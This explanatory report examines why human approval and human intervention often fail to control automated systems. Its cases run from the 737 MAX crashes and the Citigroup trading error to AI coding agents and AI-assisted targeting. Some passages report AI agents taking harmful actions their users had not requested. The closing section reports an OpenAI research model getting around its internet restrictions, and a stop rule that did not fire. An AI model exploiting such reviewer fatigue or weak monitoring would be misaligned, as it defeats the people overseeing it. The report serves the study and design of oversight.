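On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times while the first officer searched the handbook for a procedure. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller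 corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the contributing factors included the reliance on one sensor, the missing information about MCAS, the miscalibrated replacement part and poor coordination between the two pilots. The aircraft had had the same problem the night before. The crew on that flight, with an additional pilot in the cockpit, cut the electric power to the tail motor and landed safely, but their report left out much of what had happened.

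Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted tail movement as a known emergency and respond within about four seconds. That emergency normally involved continuous movement, while MCAS stopped and started. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses without the stall warning and other alerts that a bad sensor would also cause. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012. That is within the range for a runaway pitch-down in the 1997 experiment, although the pilots in that experiment flew a different kind of aircraft.

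The Lion Air crash meets all three of Woods and Sarter's conditions. MCAS acted without an instruction, the pilots had no description of it, and no display showed that it was active. A wheel beside their seats turned whenever the tail moved, but it also turned during normal flight.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 is a harder case for the theory, because the crew seems to have understood a good part of what the automation was doing. The plane crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, four months after Boeing and the American regulator had told airlines how to respond to the fault. A sensor failed soon after take-off, and the crew did cut the power to the tail motor. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air made the tail too hard to move by hand. The crew apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose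 down again.

Investigators disagreed about how much of this was due to the crew. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 blamed MCAS. The American board agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the report said too little about how the pilots handled the aircraft, particularly its speed. Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it activates only once each time the angle rises too far. MCAS also now compares both sensors, which protects even pilots who have never heard of it.

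### USS Vincennes

The Vincennes accident had a different cause, since the ship's automated system had mostly accurate data. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

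Several crew members believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared their accounts with data recorded by the ship's Aegis system. The data showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily and sent a civilian identification code. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed.

The false identification apparently began when an operator reported a military code. Fogarty thought the operator had probably left the identification equipment pointing at the airfield, where it picked up a reply from a military aircraft, while he believed he was checking the aircraft in the air. This closely resembles a mode error, since the equipment was set to check a different place from the one he thought.

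The crew's mistaken belief that the airliner was descending is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Later analysts suggested that someone may also have looked up the airliner's old track number. Aegis had automatically changed that number when it merged the ship's data with another ship's, and the old number had passed to an American aircraft that really was descending, so anyone who looked it up would have read correct data about the wrong aircraft.

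Fogarty gave more weight to stress and expectation. He thought that after the report of a military code, some of the crew unconsciously fitted later information to the attack they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment". The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, which suggests that the data could support the right conclusion, although his ship was not in a gun battle. Woods and Sarter describe a general pattern in which people need to gather and exchange more information as a situation gets worse, so a display that takes effort to read hinders them most when they have the least time.

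Of the three conditions, weak feedback best fits the Vincennes case. The information was available but hard to extract, and Aegis did not surprise the crew by launching a missile on its own. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens, which would have made the aircraft's climb easier to see. It is uncertain whether a crew already expecting an attack would have believed what the screens showed.

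### A new name for bad training?

A sceptic could say that "automation surprise" adds nothing to these accounts. Boeing made a powerful function depend on one sensor and left the function out of the manual, and an engineer can fault both decisions without a theory of human attention. Explanations that use the term can also be circular if the only evidence that a crew had lost awareness is the crash itself.

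The experiments are the best answer to the charge of circularity because they measured detection without waiting for an accident. Parasuraman and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the pattern of the automated routine's reliability, and this changed how many failures people noticed. Differences in display or training cannot explain that result. In the 737-300 simulator study, experienced pilots did clearly better than those still in training on only three of the tasks, so more time in the aircraft did not close most of the gaps.

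The sceptic has a stronger case about remedies. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, distinguishes people who misunderstand how the system works from people who lack information about its current state, and argues that no single remedy can deal with both. A chapter on MCAS in the manual might have helped the Lion Air crew, whereas the operators on the Vincennes needed a clearer screen. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, adds that researchers still disagree about what a surprise is. Some compare an individual's thinking with a standard of how it should have gone, an approach that leads more readily to retraining the pilot. Others study how people and machines together make sense of events as they unfold.

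Woods and Sarter argue that each accident needs several contributors, so they don't blame the pilot or the designer alone. That shouldn't excuse a decision as poor as relying on one sensor, but training and design are often hard to separate. One training manager told them that manufacturers were building a system that "takes more time than we have for training people". On the 737 MAX, a sales agreement linked the two. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its existing 737 pilots needed simulator training for the new model, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the differences between the aircraft, including MCAS.

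## Why human approval often fails as a check

A common answer to unreliable automation is to put a human in the loop, so that the system cannot act without approval. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because it prevents a mistake only if the person would reject it.

### What an approver needs

Suppose the warehouse manager has to approve every order her purchasing agent drafts, and it drafts an order for 5,000 boxes of paper when the offices need 500. To catch the error, she needs time to read the order and a rough idea of how much paper the offices use. She also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, because the order will look right if her screen shows only the agent's own forecast of 5,000 boxes. To stop the order, she has to be able to refuse it, which is harder if a discount ends at noon and her boss wants to know why she is holding things up.

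Human approval is a weaker check when there are too many requests to review carefully. A reviewer who receives 400 orders in 20 minutes has three seconds for each. If the first 399 are fine, she also learns to see reading them as pointless. People can tire of approval requests in the same way that they develop warning fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings because most earlier ones didn't matter.

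A manager's approval rate alone doesn't show how well she reviews orders. If one order in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of orders, and a manager who never looks at them approves 100%. The useful figure is the share of wrong orders she stops, which is hard to measure unless someone plants wrong orders on purpose.

The Army had taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust the software, and they lacked several of these things. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that the battery which shot down the British Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they had no wider picture of the airspace to compare with the software's label.

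Brookings also cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American military research organisation, on the F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down. According to that report, the operator approved a recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny". This conflicts with Hawley's account, in which the battery fired automatically. If the 2019 report is right, having a human in the loop did not prevent the shootdown.

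### The $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but set up a sale of $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the error almost minute by minute.

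A client had asked to sell futures on the MSCI World, an index of shares from many countries. The trader wanted to offset part of the risk by selling a basket of the European shares in the index. A tool that traders often used to work out such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order straight into the desk's order system. The system had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar value, into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order was more than 7,600 times too big.

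The trader did check the size. One field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the previous day's price, but the feed for that price was down, so the system used −1 instead and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The trader could either cancel everything or override every warning that could be overridden, and chose to override them without scrolling down. A final box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

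The orders went to CitiSmart, a trading system that was to sell the shares in small portions over the rest of the day. It sold $1.4 billion of them in the next 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The regulators' figures account for the whole basket:

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
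|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart began to execute them, then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed live until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Exchanges had already filled parts of 283 orders | (counted above) | $1.4 billion |
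| Total | 349 | $444 billion |

Two teams were supposed to be monitoring the trading. The one that normally monitored the firm's own trades was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. It was busy answering clients who asked why the market was falling, and it did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, and followed up four hours later. As with the e-mails at Knight, the alerts did not lead anyone to stop the trading.

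### Why the blocks held and the warnings didn't

A hard block is a limit that the trader can't override. The order system had two that applied here, which cancelled any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares of a single stock. They worked because a computer compared each order with a number, whatever the trader believed. A warning works only if it changes somebody's mind, and this trader believed the sale was for $58 million and had just seen a figure that seemed to confirm it.

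The pop-up gave the trader little reason to reconsider. According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 messages concerned hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings, mixed together. The most useful message, which should have shown that the whole basket exceeded a $100 million limit, was at the bottom of the list. It didn't give the basket's value because the system lacked the market data to calculate it. Missing price data therefore undermined both the trader's own check and the warning that should have corrected it.

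Clutter can't be the whole explanation, because the final confirmation box was short. It showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader still clicked "OK". The most likely reason seems to be habit, since people rarely read a box closely if they expect to click through it. The FCA argues that well-designed pop-ups give traders a chance to pause and reflect, but traders who click out of habit may not take it.

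The hard blocks also had a gap, because they limited each stock separately, and 291 large orders got past them. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a limit on the whole basket since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. Both regulators concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the accident. Citigroup added a basket limit there 11 days after the accident and cut the limit per stock to $250 million.

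A $4 billion limit would still let through a sale almost 70 times the size this trader intended. Firms have to set such limits above their largest legitimate trades, so smaller errors are caught only if somebody notices them. A limit also offers less protection if traders can change it without approval. The PRA found that the firm's equity derivatives traders had changed a maximum-value limit in another system 985 times over about 14 months without the approval that company policy required.

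### Following a machine's advice

The Citigroup trader dismissed the computer's output. Automation bias usually leads people to make the opposite mistake and trust the machine too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

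Participants practised on five aircraft and learned after each whether they were right. They then tried to identify ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and the aircraft's features partly or entirely hidden. After most answers they received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was correct.

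Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. If half the suggestions were wrong, about half would have matched the participant's first answer, so participants probably changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser contradicted them.

When the suggestion came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are overconfident about it, and that they learn its limits as they find out more. Participants also switched more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well in practice.

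Switching can be the right choice, and the main measure counts changes to right and wrong answers alike. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so deferring to a thoroughly tested adviser would often have been sensible. But they switched almost as often when the AI was described as unfinished as when it was described as extensively tested, a difference of less than two percentage points.

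The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little, since fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the participants. Their argument is doubtful for trained crews, but the experiment shows that an approver who can't do the task independently gives little protection, because someone who is guessing has no grounds for overruling the machine.

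### Approving a coding agent

Some of the best measurements of human approval come from coding agents, because software can record each request and answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

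Users were much more critical of plans, which set out a whole piece of work before the agent starts, and rejected 39% of them. Some users may have preferred a different design, but they must have read the plans to know that. Plans also come up less often than shell commands and are more interesting to review.

About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the approval checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

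Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through an outside firm for a study they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

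That decline is what warning fatigue would produce. But even the fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands out of six, so cutting the number of requests alone would not have made them good reviewers.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic check, in which a language model reviews each action. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers had caught six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the share of commands stopped to only 89.6%.

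Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was announcing that the automatic check would become the default. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and a programmer whose own database was about to be deleted might have read more carefully. Data from real use support the result, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users choose their own settings, and those who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

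With experience, users tend to move from being in the loop, where they approve each step, to being on the loop, where they watch the agent instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt more when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Watching may be a better use of their attention, provided that they notice trouble before the agent does something irreversible.

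### Approving targets in the war with Iran

American commanders insisted that people kept control of targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. In the same statement, he said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images with other intelligence to help staff find and rank targets.

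General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that the United States had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer because staff work in parallel. If 50 officers had divided the targets between them and worked around the clock, they could have spent 72 minutes on each one. Staff also prepare targets in advance. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 11,000 targets in 29 days, or about 380 a day. The first day's total was nearly three times that average, which would fit a campaign that began with a list drawn up before the war.

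There is better evidence that preparation itself became much faster. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. With a 40-hour week, the Iraq figures imply at least 50 hours of work per target. One person working 12 hours every day for two weeks would have about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he was describing planning, so other people may have reviewed the targets afterwards.

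Nobody has published how long American reviewers spent on each target. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time available for review is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that operators in Israel's war in Gaza spent "mere seconds" verifying targets that AI had suggested. Hehir was arguing for legal limits on autonomous weapons, and the claim does not establish how long reviewers took in Iran.

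On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The site had once been part of a military compound, and American targeting data still listed it as military even though a wall had separated it from the rest of the compound since some time between 2013 and 2016.

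The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late November. Most of the public information comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their account that the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, and that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never promised.

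The Pentagon had also cut its teams for reducing civilian harm, and none of their members reviewed the Minab site before the attack, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. They might have supplied an independent view. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. A reviewer who reads a justification drafted from the same faulty record has no independent check on that record.

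None of this shows that AI chose the school. Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame for leaving the data out of date, and a wrong database entry could have led to the same strike without AI. The stronger criticism is that faster preparation left fewer chances for someone to look at the site and notice a playground. Speed also had benefits elsewhere. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, cites a general who said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Brennan concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

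### When review does catch errors

People sometimes catch machines' errors, as when officers disbelieved false warnings of nuclear attack. At Citigroup, neither monitoring team found the error, but the trader found it 11 minutes after overriding the warnings.

At 9:07 the trader opened a separate system that shows the desk's overall risk, to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a positive exposure of $1.075 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. They then went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled the sale at 9:10. The trader noticed the error because the figure in the risk system differed from the one they expected. The faulty field in the order system had shown the expected number, and the 711 warnings had not given the trader a clear total. The discovery was also partly luck, since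 the trader had opened the risk system to check something else.

Anthropic's engineers tested their automatic check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it let 17% through. They concluded that it was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. People had caught a few of those cases, which were in the collection because an employee had refused the action. But including cases because a person caught them would favour human reviewers, and the study of paid testers did not measure how much a careful specialist would catch.

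The evidence for human review is therefore strongest when decisions are few, the reviewer knows what to expect, and the information comes from outside the system under review. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people also monitored well when they had nothing else to do. A firm that can't provide these conditions for thousands of small actions would do better to use hard limits and automatic checks for most of them, and have people review the plans and the unusual cases.

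Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", regardless of who made the decision. A later check saved Citigroup a lot of money because most of the shares were still unsold. Checking after a missile strike cannot undo it, but it allows people to correct the record before the next strike.

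But the correction has to reach the people who approve. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes at the Minab site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, where the school remained listed as a military facility for another seven years.

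## Why people often cannot stop a running system in time

When a system acts without waiting for someone to approve each action, its supervisor has to notice a mistake and stop the system while the damage is still growing. Whether she can do this in time depends on how fast the system does harm and how quickly she responds.

### A time budget

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the harm a faulty system does before somebody stops it:

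harm ≈ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to halt)

The faulty paper-buying program orders 500 boxes a night. If the manager takes three days to notice the extra orders, find the cause and switch the program off, she ends up with about 1,500 boxes, so her slow response causes only a nuisance.

In 2012, leftover code caused Knight Capital's order router to start trading by mistake, and the firm had very little time to stop it. The router built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes. At an even rate, that is about $2.5 million a second, so Knight would have passed the $2 million limit on the account that held them in less than a second. Even if somebody had noticed the problem and shut down the router after one minute, the firm would have had about $150 million of unwanted positions.

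Most of that exposure would not have turned into losses. Knight lost about $460 million, or roughly 7 cents per dollar of unwanted positions and about $10 million per minute of trading. A single minute would probably have cost less than $10 million, because a firm can close a small position without moving the price much.

These figures assume a constant rate, which is almost certainly wrong. The technicians' attempted repair set the old code running on all eight servers instead of one, which shows that a wrong diagnosis can raise the rate of harm as well as use up time. The SEC's order doesn't give the time of the repair. Suppose it happened after 20 minutes, with one server running the old code until then and eight running it for the remaining 25 minutes. If each server built up positions equally fast, the rate would have been about $30 million per server per minute. On these assumptions,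 Knight would have passed its limit in four seconds instead of one, still too fast for a person to prevent, but about 90% of the unwanted positions would have come after the attempted repair.

Knight's senior staff noticed the problem at the opening, so they spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing it and deciding what to do. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They could have disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterwards, so that diagnosis did not delay the shutdown.

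Disconnecting the router was also risky, because it handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares and a false alarm would have stranded customers' orders. But waiting was probably riskier. If the staff had thought there was only a one in ten chance that the trades were mistakes, each further minute of investigation would have cost an expected $1 million, at the average rate of loss. They didn't know that rate at the time, which is a good reason for a firm to set its disconnection rule before an incident.

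### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and a driver sat at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

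| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
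| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead; recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Starts to steer left |

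The software detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph, and full braking could have stopped it in about a fifth of that distance. For the next 4.4 seconds, the software kept reclassifying her and recalculating her path. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change it had to start again, often by treating her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

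When the software finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard while the driver took over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

Even without the pause, the software would not have braked hard. Uber had limited how strongly it could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking. Within those limits, the car needed about 40 metres to stop, and it had only about 22. When a collision was no longer avoidable, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently. The car could brake much harder than Uber's software allowed. If it had braked fully at that point, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take effect, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 19 mph instead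 of 39, which might have saved her life.

The driver had been streaming a television show. She began to steer about a second after she looked up, a normal reaction time, but braked only after the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and rarely checked the recordings of its operators.

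The finding about the driver is reasonable only because she was supposed to watch the road continuously. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's design relied on her for the first 5.4 seconds after detection without telling her that the software could not consistently identify an object ahead. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. It also put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

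### How long drivers take to respond

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond when an automated car asks them to take over. The average was a little under three seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and faster if the situation was urgent or the warning used sound or vibration.

The average takeover time is a poor guide for a designer because the slowest drivers take much longer. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, and drivers who had been reading tended to be slower. At 45 mph a car travels more than 500 metres in 26 seconds. Some of those drivers would surely have reacted faster in an emergency, but they might not have driven well. Christian Gold and colleagues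 found in 2013 that drivers given five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner than drivers given seven, but generally handled the situation worse.

These experiments measure the response to a warning, so they leave out the time a driver takes to notice a problem the car has missed. Reminders to pay attention only partly solve this. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported that drivers using Tesla's Autopilot quickly learned the timing of the car's reminders. They responded in time to stop the warnings from escalating, but they may not have been watching the road in between.

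### Price movements that last milliseconds

In financial markets, an incident can be over before anyone notices it. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argues that people can no longer intervene at these speeds and that the market then behaves differently. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes 18,520 sudden price movements in American shares between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day. In each, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds, and one crash lasted 25 milliseconds.

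A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice something and react physically. Johnson and colleagues found that price movements lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. The distribution of price movement sizes also changed below about one second. They took this as a sign that trading programs alone were setting prices at those speeds.

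The researchers included only movements shorter than 1.5 seconds, so all the events they studied were too fast for people by definition. They found that there were many such events and that the pattern changed near the limit of human reaction time. The explanation is disputed. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, attributed at least 60% of such events mainly to large market orders. These are instructions to trade immediately at whatever price is available, and a person can place one as easily as a program can.

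In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) extended that work to 100 heavily traded shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase partly reflects a single day in January 2021, when 444 events occurred in American Airlines shares as investors who had bet against certain companies rushed to buy back their shares. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the largest price jumps tended to follow small volumes of trading. This suggests that prices jumped because there were few offers to trade near the current price. Henrichs and colleagues point out that any kind of trader can cause such a shortage by cancelling offers. They could not rule out other causes because they didn't have the full list of offers at each moment.

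The thin-market explanation seems better supported than the idea that fast programs cause most of these events, but a person can't halt a 25-millisecond crash whatever started it. Most of these movements were too small to count as a loss of control, which in this report requires serious harm. In Braun and colleagues' data, a quarter of the prices had almost recovered after one trade, though fewer than 40% recovered completely within 100 trades.

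### The Fire Scout flight towards Washington

A person can't stop a machine that doesn't receive their commands, even when there is plenty of time. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in Maryland. The operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off, according to the aviation magazine FlightGlobal.

Engineers expect radio links to fail, so they program drones with a fallback. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, was supposed to return to base when it lost contact, but it flew about 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that an "unfortunate user action" also contributed, but does not identify it. The software fault was in the program meant to take over when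 the operators could no longer send commands, so for a while neither they nor the backup controlled the aircraft.

The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. They had been without control for about 20 minutes according to Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010), or about 30 according to IEEE Spectrum, which also reports that the military nearly sent fighter jets to intercept the helicopter. In CBS News's *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, a Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from Washington. At the speed these figures imply, it would have needed at least another half hour to get there, even on a direct course.

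The second ground station was useful because of that slack. A missile would have covered the same distance in a few minutes, while the operators might still have been trying to reconnect. The second station also worked only because the aircraft could still receive a signal. It would not have helped with the drones that Russia reportedly launched at Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which had no antennas for contacting an operator.

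### When stopping is dangerous

The Fire Scout's designers had it fly home if it lost its control link because a helicopter can't just stop. If it hovers, it eventually runs out of fuel, and if it lands straight away, it may hit people or buildings. Returning to base is usually better, but the way back might cross a busy flight path. Somebody has to choose the response before the flight, without knowing where the aircraft will be when the link fails.

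Halting a system doesn't always make the situation safe, and the time budget runs until somebody has done so. A stopped car can be a hazard on a motorway, and the Navy's idling drone boats became a hazard to other vessels in 2025. At Knight, shutting down the router ended the unwanted orders but left the firm with billions of dollars of shares, whose prices could still move against it until it got rid of them.

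A supervisor may also delay stopping a system because she expects the halt to cause a smaller accident for which she will be blamed. She may then keep looking for a better option until it is too late to prevent the larger one. A tested procedure for stopping safely can reduce the harm from a halt and help her decide sooner.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with two 35 mm barrels killed nine soldiers during a South African army exercise at the Lohatla training ground. It fired on soldiers near the other guns in its position.

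The cause is disputed. An army spokesman initially said that the computerised gun seemed to have jammed and then opened fire uncontrollably, and newspapers reported a possible software fault. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, later said an inquiry had found an undetected mechanical failure. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on South African air-defence systems, doubted that the cause was purely mechanical. The accident is often listed among those caused by robots or AI, but it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons because the official explanation doesn't involve software choosing a target.

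The accident still raises the problem of stopping a machine that is dangerous to approach. According to early press reports, an officer tried to shut the gun down and could not, and the gun emptied two 250-round magazines. At about 18 rounds a second from both barrels combined, that would take nearly half a minute, long enough for somebody to press a switch if one was within reach and out of the line of fire. Later accounts describe a single burst of perhaps 20 rounds, which would have lasted about a second. In that case no switch would have helped, and only a physical stop that kept the barrels from turning towards the soldiers could have protected them.

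### OpenAI's 35-second switch

A person may also have a working stop command and not know whether to use it. In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI got around restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, in the technology publication Diario TI, reports that monitoring software raised an alert within about 15 minutes and that a person began to review it a few minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

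A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would halt a process if staff couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was a false positive, as described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A rule like this is useful because the process is stopped even when nobody makes a decision. The September run continued far beyond 30 minutes after the alert, so either the rule did not yet cover it or neither a person nor an automated system carried the rule out.

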